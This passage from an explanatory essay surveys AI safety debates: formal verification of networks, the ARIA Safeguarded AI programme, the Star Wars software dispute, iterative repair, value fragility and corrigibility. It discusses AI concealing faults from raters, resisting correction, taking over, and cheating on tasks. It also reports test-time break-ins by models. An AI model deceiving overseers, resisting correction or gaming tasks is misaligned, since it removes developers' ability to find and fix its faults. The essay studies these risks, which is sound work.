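|---|---|---|
| Demand stays between 80 and 120 MW | World model | At 130 MW, the line carries 51 MW |
| The generator delivers what the network asks for | World model | If it delivers 3 per cent less, the line carries up to 51.1 MW |
| The sensor reads demand correctly | World model | If it reads 5 MW too low at peak demand, the line carries 53 MW |
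| 50 MW is the right limit, and the only one that matters | Specification | The line may overheat on a hot day, or the voltage may drop |
| The verifier and its computer work | Verifier | The proof may be invalid |

Engineers can build some of these doubts into the world model. If they allow for a sensor error of up to 1.25 MW, the flow stays within 50 MW and the proof still holds. For a larger error, they would have to change the network or buy a thicker line.

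A controller also acts repeatedly, so even a small chance of error at each step adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only about 90 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent requires an ε of about one in 105 million. Engineers can learn ε only from experience, so the limits of testing apply here too.

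For this reason they also want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong. They want a simpler backup controller that can take over, because switching the AI off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI as capable as people. However clever an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible. People could therefore use programs even from an AI they don't trust, if the AI supplied a proof that each program obeys certain rules. This idea is called proof-carrying code. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof.

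They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and spread it by drone. Under their scheme, the design software, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

The scheme would require a worldwide standard for powerful hardware and a different kind of AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model "appear far too messy" to verify easily. Neural networks would help discover a method, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks. The claim that an AI cannot fake a proof also assumes that the proof checker has no faults, but Kumar's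 false proof got past two of Lean's checkers.

### Is the world too complicated?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues, much as Smith does, that proofs are about symbols, not about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

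Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect someone would take a simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state. A team at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

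A commenter replied that the proposed guarantees are narrower, such as a proof that a DNA machine cannot make certain pathogens. This is a good answer for known pathogens, because the machine only has to compare each order with a list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That would require the biological knowledge that Dickson says nobody has.

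Some properties are hard even to state. Dickson asks whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation when presented out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the harm depends on what happens after someone takes the advice. A rule against advice the AI believes is harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could choose something easier to measure, such as how many users go to hospital, but an AI could reduce that number by persuading sick people to stay at home.

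Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. This seems right, and the table of assumptions about the power line is an example. They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI could do harm by predicting only what one plan depends on, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every way harm could occur.

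People are especially hard to predict, so one suggestion is that the model allow for a set of things a person might do. A driverless car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. Choosing the set is difficult, because a car that allowed for everything a pedestrian could do might never move.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call the results. Dickson accepts that formal methods will make cars and drones safer, but regards any figure for how often they will crash as an estimate, not a guarantee. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) favours formal verification but argues that many papers about it claim substantially too much. As Dickson says, a DNA machine with a 1 per cent chance of making a pathogen would reassure nobody. An upper limit of one in a billion on that chance would be worth having, even if it held only under stated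 assumptions. Proofs of narrower properties would also be worth having, such as proof that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials or that an AI chip can be switched off remotely.

Dickson also doubts that AI will improve world models in time. He expected AI to help with proofs, and it has become much better at them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of 423 tasks that asked for code with a proof. That progress doesn't address his doubt, which was about modelling bodies, minds and societies, where a proof assistant is little use.

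Guarantees are also hard to verify in practice. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine must still check whether the actual machine matches the one in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

### How large a network can be verified?

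Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property being checked in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

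The table gives the winner's results on some of these sets.

| What the networks do | Weights | Numbers that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Help aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Recognise indoor objects after a tiny camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Generate pictures of a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
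| Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Size is not the only obstacle. The picture generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs can vary, all within small ranges. The photograph classifiers are much smaller but were harder, partly because thousands of their inputs can change at once. Ladner and colleagues also include a set about power grids, with networks of up to 680,000 weights that choose generator settings. It covers line limits, voltages and the balance of supply and demand, though its creators concede that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

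Leading language models have thousands of times as many weights as the largest network in the table. One set of problems tests vision transformers, image classifiers that share a basic design with language models, but these have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. One language task uses a network of about 4,000 weights that classifies sentences from only 30 input numbers.

Most of the image problems involve small changes to an image. A proof might show that a photograph of a cat keeps its label when every colour value shifts by up to 2 parts in 255, but not that the network recognises cats. Developers can train networks so that such proofs are easier. One network trained this way classified 83.5 per cent of photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that 66 per cent would stay correct under changes of that size. For a network of the same design that had to withstand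 changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

The tools also have faults. One gave 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a last-minute bug. The competition's winner had one such result. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, had none and settled 3,108 problems. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

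### Proofs from a model's internals

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about its behavior much shorter. Suppose a tiny language model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. But if researchers find that the model works by giving more attention to larger numbers, much of the proof can deal with pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64² = 4,096.

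In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small models that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker limits, but a better understanding of a model gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors from each part of the calculation they could not explain, and a leading language model has vastly more such parts.

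Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that analyzed a network trained to add and wrote Python code for the method it had learned. The researchers then proved that the method adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Programmers already knew how to write code for addition, but nobody knows how to write ordinary code that can hold a conversation as well as a language model.

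### A change of plan at ARIA

The UK research funding agency ARIA has a programme called Safeguarded AI that tries to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched it, and its original plan dates from early 2024. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

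Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a second version in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for AI-assisted proof. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann notes that formally verified software, including seL4, has withstood sustained attacks in tests on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

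In the new version, Ammann acknowledges that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind works like an argument about a marble in a bowl. If friction always reduces the marble's energy, the marble can never climb higher than where it started, and we can know this without calculating its path. For a grid, an AI would search for a quantity that serves the same purpose as the marble's energy, and a small trusted program would check that this quantity always decreases.

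The drone problems in the competition use certificates of this kind, and the winner settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. But in those problems a second neural network simulates the drone's motion, and it only approximates real flight, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

The programme has become more practical, but it has also moved away from the original question. Using AI to prove that a bank's software is secure would limit the damage a misbehaving AI could do, but it would not guarantee how the AI itself behaves. Security experts seem to see some value in guarantees about AI agents as well. The survey in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties, such as preventing an AI from sending out data without permission, ninth in importance.

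### From provable properties to ones nobody can state

These examples run from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A filter never passes on a command to open a particular valve. Engineers can prove this today, because the filter is a short piece of ordinary code.
2. A collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights gives acceptable advice across a stated range of inputs. Current tools can either prove this or find an exception.
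3. An image classifier with a few million weights keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly. Tools can settle this for many images, one image at a time.
4. A controller keeps a drone stable or a power line below its limit. For small networks, engineers can prove this in a simplified model of the drone or the grid.
5. A leading language model never outputs a particular password, whatever the prompt. This is easy to state exactly, but nobody can prove it about the model itself. A filter outside the model could block the password, though perhaps not the same password spelled backwards.
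6. A DNA machine never makes anything that could start an epidemic. Engineers can state and prove this for a list of known sequences, but not for viruses that nobody has seen.
7. An AI assistant never gives harmful advice and always does what its makers intended. Nobody knows how to state this exactly.

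## Does advanced AI have to be right the first time?

Hardly any of the software people rely on has been proved correct. It became dependable because people used it, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. If developers can do the same with advanced AI, faults in the first version matter much less. The argument from imperfect software therefore depends on whether developers can still fix AI as it becomes more powerful. Computer scientists had a similar dispute forty years ago about a system that would have had to work the first time anyone used it.

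### The missile-defence dispute

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in space and on the ground. Its software would have to pick out thousands of warheads from among many more decoys and aim a weapon at each, in the half hour or so the missiles took to arrive.

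David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of software for military aircraft, sat on the programme's computing panel until he resigned in June 1985. Parnas (1985) called programming "a trial and error craft" in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Programmers do not expect to be right the first time. They test and correct a program, release it when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy their managers, and let users find more. The armed forces flew programmers to navy ships by helicopter to repair software. In Vietnam, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

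A nuclear war would leave no time for this. Nobody could test the system realistically beforehand either, and the Soviets could change their decoys and tactics on the day of the attack. Parnas thought proving the software correct would not help, because nobody could write a specification worth trusting. He said he could not build the system even with unlimited resources and did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

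The rest of the panel replied in December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed that the designs it had seen were not feasible, but blamed the contractors, who had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory. The panel preferred to divide the satellites into small battle groups that could act with little help from one another, so that engineers could test each battle group separately and work out from the results how the whole system would perform.

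The United States already reasoned this way about its own missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, and one missile's failure does not cause another's, about 80 per cent should hit in a war. Looser coordination also seemed to lose little efficiency. In the panel's simulations, satellites that chose their own targets during the missiles' launch phase needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued for decentralising and compared a centralised communication system to a string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb fails.

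This reply works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that fewer than 80 work is less than one in a thousand. But if they all run the same software, and it has a 10 per cent chance of having a fault that only a real attack would expose, there is a 10 per cent chance that every group fails at once. The panel suggested using different suppliers, but a year later Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes. The panel also conceded that nobody could test the full system except in a war, and that some of the remaining coordination could be tested only in simulation.

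### What the dispute settled

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to investigate. OTA reported in 1988 that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It pointed out that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after years of use and modification. Programme officials answered that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed earlier systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

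The telephone engineers' own experience supported Parnas. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) quotes a letter to Congress in which AT&T Bell Labs staff said that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first added to the network, despite rigorous tests.

In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) reviewed a 1985 debate between Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. Roughly, Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer concluded that Parnas was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted him.

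The United States never built the full system, so neither side could point to experience. Parnas showed that nobody could justify high confidence in it before its first real use, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have failed. His argument applies less strongly to easier tasks. Bowyer notes that people who accept it often still think a defence against a handful of missiles is possible, probably because engineers could build in enough spare capacity to survive some failures.

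Advanced AI resembles missile defence in important ways. Nobody can safely rehearse the moment when an AI first has the power to overrule people, and nobody has an exact specification of how the AI should behave then. In both cases the software may also face an intelligent opponent, and with AI the opponent could be the software itself.

Missile defence would have sat idle until the day it was needed, whereas people use AI systems constantly and see many of their failures. In the 1985 debate, Parnas rejected a comparison between missile defence and the space shuttle because NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, while a president cannot ask the enemy to postpone a war. AI developers are closer to NASA's position because they can delay a model they don't trust, although competition may make that difficult.

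### The case that there is only one chance

Yampolskiy treats the first superintelligence much as Parnas treated the first nuclear war. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether it helped that AI improves in small steps, letting people make each system safe before building the next. Yampolskiy answered that nobody had yet made any system safe at its level of capability, since people had gotten every large language model to do something its developers did not intend. This is a fair description of the record, but everyone survived those failures, and developers used many of them to improve later models.

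In his better argument, he accepts that defenders "can definitely keep up for a while", but expects the gap in intelligence to become too wide eventually. Defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. This disadvantage applies to preventing attacks more than to recovering from them. Banks, for example, survive many successful frauds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more precise version of this claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into a time before any AI could defeat humanity and a time after. They argue that engineers can learn from mistakes only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, under conditions that nobody has tested. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

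Engineers can repair a distant space probe only if it still receives commands and carries them out. Voyager 1 still did in 2024, so engineers could get it working again from 24 billion kilometres away by moving some of its code out of a failed memory chip. In 1982 a faulty command sent to the Viking 1 lander on Mars overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and engineers never regained contact. Developers can likewise repair a faulty AI if it accepts correction. If its fault is that it resists correction, they are in the position of the Viking team, but with a system that could still do harm.

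Slow progress does not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because some step, however small, will still be the first to take AI past the danger point. An AI that understood its situation might also behave well until it was past that point, so its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later. But small steps make it more likely that some AI will misjudge its chances, try too early and fail where people can see it. The models that attacked real companies during tests in 2026 were reckless and showed no sign of waiting for a better opportunity. More capable models might not be so careless.

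### The case for gradual repair

LeCun expects no decisive moment of this kind. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and the assistants will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues, in their account, that new weapons have always led to countermeasures and that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They differ on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures.

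The spread of breakthroughs gives defenders the same tools as attackers, but it may protect them less than LeCun hopes because they can also end up with the same faults. If the attacking AI and the assistant meant to block it come from the same base model, an argument that fools one may fool the other.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI will quietly improve itself until nobody can stop it. He argues that such an AI would begin as an ordinary product, tested for the jobs its owners give it, and that they would have to miss every sign of trouble along the way. Critics reply that serious faults can survive years of testing and heavy use. Heartbleed, a fault in a widely used encryption library, let attackers read private data from a large share of the internet's servers and went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a fault in a common logging tool, let attackers take control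 of machines and lasted more than seven years.

These examples show that well-used software can still have serious faults. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's main point, because both programs did what their owners wanted in normal use, neither acted to hide its fault, and people could repair the faults once they found them.

Repair does not have to be perfect to work. Adams reports estimates that fixing one error in a large program has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. If each fix removes one fault and adds q new ones on average, then clearing N faults takes:

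N / (1 − q) fixes

Starting with 1,000 faults, programmers need about 1,050 fixes if q, the average number of new faults each fix creates, is 0.05, and 2,000 if q is 0.5. The work eventually ends as long as q stays below 1. If q is above 1, the number of faults keeps rising however hard the programmers work. Nobody knows q for a trained model. It could be higher than for ordinary code, and it is harder to measure because some of the new faults may not show.

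### When problems stay hidden

AI safety researcher John Wentworth centres his argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) on hidden problems. He grants that trial and error solves most engineering problems, and thinks humanity will probably be fine if it also works for AI. He therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail. This is an argument about where to direct effort, and it does not show that trial and error is likely to fail.

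Repeated repair can fail if an AI's capability jumps suddenly or if the AI deceives its developers. Wentworth also describes failures that require neither. Developers can repair only the problems they notice, so repeated repair tends to leave the others in place.

Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and human raters can see 90 of them. Each round of training removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, about 3 visible habits and all 10 hidden ones remain. The model is much better, but more than three quarters of its remaining bad habits are hidden. Now suppose that one in ten of the apparent repairs only teaches the model to conceal the habit. The raters see the same progress, from 90 bad habits to 3, while the number of hidden ones rises from 10 to about 19.

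People may also fail to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and the user shares it online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the AI would have said yes. A test of the AI would detect nothing wrong, and by the time anyone notices the problem, the plans have spread widely.

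Developers can find some hidden problems by setting up opportunities for a model to misbehave, studying its internal activity, or searching old records for unreported incidents. Anthropic found most of the break-ins that occurred during its tests by searching records. Wentworth's argument is strongest where people do not know what to search for, as with the generator.

### Does any lasting risk make disaster certain?

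Even if people survive the first superintelligence, Yampolskiy's safety machine has to keep working for a century or more. It is tempting to conclude that any risk that never goes away must end in disaster. If the risk is a constant h per year, that is correct. The chance of disaster within T years is:

1 − exp(−hT)

With h at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 9.5 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over a thousand years and 99.3 per cent over five thousand. It approaches 100 per cent as the period gets longer.

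But a constant risk is an assumption, and repair is a reason to doubt it. In general, hT in the formula becomes the sum of the risks for all the years. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The first decade adds 1 per cent to the sum, the second 0.5 per cent, the third 0.25 per cent, and so on:

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

The chance of disaster is then about 2 per cent, however long the future lasts, even though the risk never reaches zero.

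This works only if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls to half that after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30 and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit and disaster is certain eventually. But the chance of disaster is only about 2.4 per cent after a century, and it takes some 10³¹ years to reach 50 per cent, by which time the stars will have burned out. A proof that disaster is certain eventually may therefore be a poor guide to the risk over any period that people care about.

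The comforting version could be wrong for two reasons. The first is that the number of systems could grow. If the risk from each system halves every decade but the number of systems doubles, the total risk stays the same, and the chance over a century is back to 9.5 per cent.

If the risk starts high, at 10 per cent a year in the first decade, and halves every decade after that, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent in the first decade and 86 per cent overall. Most of the danger then comes before repair has had time to help. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something close to this. The formula cannot show whether they are right, but it does show that their dispute with the gradualists is mainly about the first few years of very powerful AI. The length of the future matters much less, provided the risk falls quickly after those years.

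### What makes repair work

Adams draws on OTA's analysis to list conditions under which people come to trust large software systems, and compares missile defence with the telephone network. The last two columns here apply the same conditions to AI.

| Condition | Missile defence | Telephone network | AI assistants in 2026 | First AI able to overpower people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use before people depend on it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
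| Predictable surroundings | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap failures | No | Yes | Usually | Not the worst ones |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | No | No |
| Well-understood predecessor | No | Yes | Partly | Disputed |

Today's assistants meet enough of these conditions for trial and error to work reasonably well. The first AI able to overpower people would be much more like missile defence, except perhaps in the last row. If earlier models are good predecessors, developers can do most of their learning on systems too weak to cause a disaster. This works only if early failures are visible, survivable and informative about later systems.

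A failure can meet some of these conditions and not others. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The failure was obvious, and other firms could learn from it, but Knight did not survive as an independent company. If advanced AI caused a failure that humanity did not survive, no one would be left to learn from it.

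The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were survivable but barely visible, since the earliest went undetected for months. They were somewhat informative, because the company could recreate the faulty set-up and see whether newer models behaved better.

Whether failures are informative is the hardest condition to judge, because a new kind of system can bring problems that earlier systems never had. Engineers had used steam to pump water out of mines for decades before anyone built a steam-powered wagon around 1769, but working on pumps had given them no practice with brakes. Similarly, working on a chatbot gives developers little practice with a system that could copy itself to other computers or run a company. Working on agents gives them more, which is a reason to study weak agents closely before building strong ones.

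Developers can partly measure how well their lessons carry over from one model to the next. Each time they train a more capable model, they could first apply the safety methods that worked on the previous one, unchanged, and count the failures before making repairs. If that count kept falling with each generation, it would support LeCun. If it kept rising, or if most of the serious failures were of new kinds, each model would be another first attempt, and Yampolskiy would have the better case. The measurement would still cover only models too weak to win a contest with humanity, and only failures that somebody noticed.

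## How close to the intended behaviour is close enough?

If developers get only one attempt at building an AI able to overrule people, a lot depends on how much error that attempt can contain and still succeed. Researchers disagree about whether a small error in an AI's goals is more like a shelf cut a millimetre too short, which still holds books, or a password with one wrong character, which is useless.

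### What a goal leaves out

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the password view in 2009. In *Value is Fragile* he argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morality. He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but never got bored. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had done either. He thought that several different omissions would each destroy almost all of the future's value, but not that every omission would.

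The reasoning is that a strong optimiser will give up any amount of something it does not count to get slightly more of something it does. Suppose an AI planning a school's week has 30 hours to divide between lessons (L) and play (P). The week's value to the children is L × P, so neither is worth anything without the other. The best plan has 15 hours of each and a value of 225. But the AI's measure counts only L, so it schedules 30 hours of lessons and no play, which gives a value of 0.

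The school currently has 20 hours of lessons and 10 of play, for a value of 200. If the AI may move only one hour, it chooses 21 and 9, and the value drops to 189. With no limit on how many hours it may move, it chooses 30 and 0, and the value drops to zero. The measure is equally wrong in both cases, but following it does far more damage when the AI can move as many hours as it likes.

The damage also depends on how the two goods combine. If the true value were √L + √P, so that each was worth something alone, a week of only lessons would still have 71 per cent of the best possible value. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the AI can maximise its measure without being stopped and some parts of human value are worth little without the others.

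Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts the conclusion for an AI that pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible, though he has yet to see anyone work out the theory rigorously. He also points out that the same reasoning applies to people, whose values differ slightly. If it is right, one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to another. Some goals also seem less fragile, such as one that is mainly about preventing suffering.

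Yudkowsky himself now puts less weight on the argument. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to approximately learn some of what people want during training, but thinks the outcome it rates highest will be far from what they hoped for.

### Faces and missing nostrils

Yudkowsky's examples all leave something out completely. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that an AI which learns its values from examples would make this kind of mistake. Someone describing a face in writing might forget to mention nostrils, but a program that has learned from many photographs of faces will include them, and its faces will be only slightly off.

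A learned measure for the school might count both lessons and play but give lessons too much weight, for instance L⁰·⁶ × P⁰·⁴. An AI that maximised this measure would choose 18 hours of lessons and 12 of play, giving a true value of 216, or 96 per cent of the best possible. An error of this kind does little harm however hard the AI optimises.

Grace's reply assumes that the learned measure stays roughly right for every option the AI considers. A face generator normally produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. Such a search may well find something that is not a face. Similarly, a measure learned from ordinary schools, which hold no lessons at three in the morning, might rate a week full of them highly. People are also much better at recognising a bad face than a bad plan for society, so they would be slower to notice an error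 in the plan. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that an AI's values could differ from people's by more than is commonly acknowledged.

Grace's second objection is that the fragility argument seems to assume that one AI suddenly takes over and keeps the same values forever. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep changing it, the important question is whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and law and social pressure partly restrain them. This objection holds only if AI remains correctable as it becomes more powerful.

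### An AI that wants correction

Paul Christiano thinks an AI could help people correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and stay in control. Such an AI switches off when someone presses the off button because it knows the person wants it to. He thinks it could know this without an accurate picture of human values, since it is easy to predict that people want the button to work and do not want to be deceived.

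A corrigible AI would also build successors to match people's wishes rather than its own, because it would know that people want its mistakes fixed. Christiano compares its progress to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps do not matter, rather than along a balance beam.

Suppose each generation of AI removes half of the error it inherits and adds 1 unit of its own. If the first system has an error of 20 units, the next three have errors of 11, 6.5 and 4.25. The error eventually settles at 2 from any starting point, as long as each system accepts correction. But suppose a system with an error above 30 resists correction and passes its goals on unchanged. Then an error that starts at 29 still falls to 2, while one that starts at 31 never improves. In this example, the first system can be far from perfect, but its error can't be above 30.

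Christiano therefore assumes that developers can start close enough to the intended behaviour and that no later change moves an AI outside that range. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would do so, and that an AI which has learned to accept correction may stop accepting it in unfamiliar situations. His optimism does not cover an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with people, because a slight difference in those goals could make it their adversary.

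*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) reports that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes, so an AI that starts with imperfect goals can be harder to correct. It also proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into one under which the AI accepts correction. Roughly, the AI is trained to choose actions by the reward it would expect if it could block changes without penalty, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them.

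*The limits of corrigibility* objects that, outside a few simple cases, an AI cannot be strongly corrigible until someone has worked out what people value. For example, an AI that must not manipulate voters needs to know whether telling them a well-chosen fact is informing or manipulating them, and people disagree about that.

Another proposal applies the ravine idea to AI research. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), developers could start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months, then ask it to build a successor reliable on 24-month tasks, and so on. The first AI would not have to be trustworthy enough to run the world. A commenter replied that someone still has to judge whether each successor really follows instructions better, and that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.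 This is a serious problem because, if the judge is wrong, each generation may add errors that look like corrections.

### Motives and options together

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the 2025 essay, thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down the harmful options it actually gets, rather than one whose goals are good enough to run the universe.

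Carlsmith compares this task to sorting photographs. A program whose concept of a cat is slightly off can still sort most photographs correctly, even if the image it rates as most cat-like looks nothing like a cat. Similarly, suppose training has taught an AI to value "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every training case but differs from it in some strange ones. If the AI rejects every action that fails a check for schmonesty, it will probably still reject most lies, and the mistakes it does make need not be attempts to take power. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals are ruinous, but no similar argument about slightly wrong reasons for refusing to do harm.

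How good those reasons have to be depends on what the AI could get away with. In an essay from February 2025, Carlsmith imagines an employee who would have a 50 per cent chance of stealing $10 million if she hacked her company's payment system. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to fail, and how happy she is in her job.

Suppose she rates her present life at 0, life with the money at +10 and getting caught at −12. Even if she has no scruples at all, stealing is worth:

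0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1

So she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 95 per cent, stealing is worth:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 8.9

Now only scruples that outweigh 8.9 will stop her. Her motives haven't changed, but they are no longer good enough for the situation.

For AI, this means that developers can accept less perfect motives if they monitor a system closely and limit what it can reach. But an AI that could easily take over in many ways would have little to fear from failure, and if it objected to one method, such as lying, it could choose another. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, likewise argues that giving an AI moral rules is a less reliable way to make it behave safely than it seems.

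Carlsmith's argument therefore works best for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help make their successors safe. It also depends on an AI's good behaviour in testing being genuine and carrying over to situations where it could do serious harm. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands.

The kind of error may also matter more than its size. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that has come to want high scores from a grader. Nobody intended this, but developers could satisfy the AI by giving it high scores as long as they did not catch it behaving dangerously. They could not satisfy an AI that wanted as much of the world's energy as it could get.

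### Does safety only make the fall higher?

Even if safety measures make failures rarer, they might do harm by delaying the first one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Safety* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only mean that she falls from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones.

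Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. It has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI can be expected to be when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

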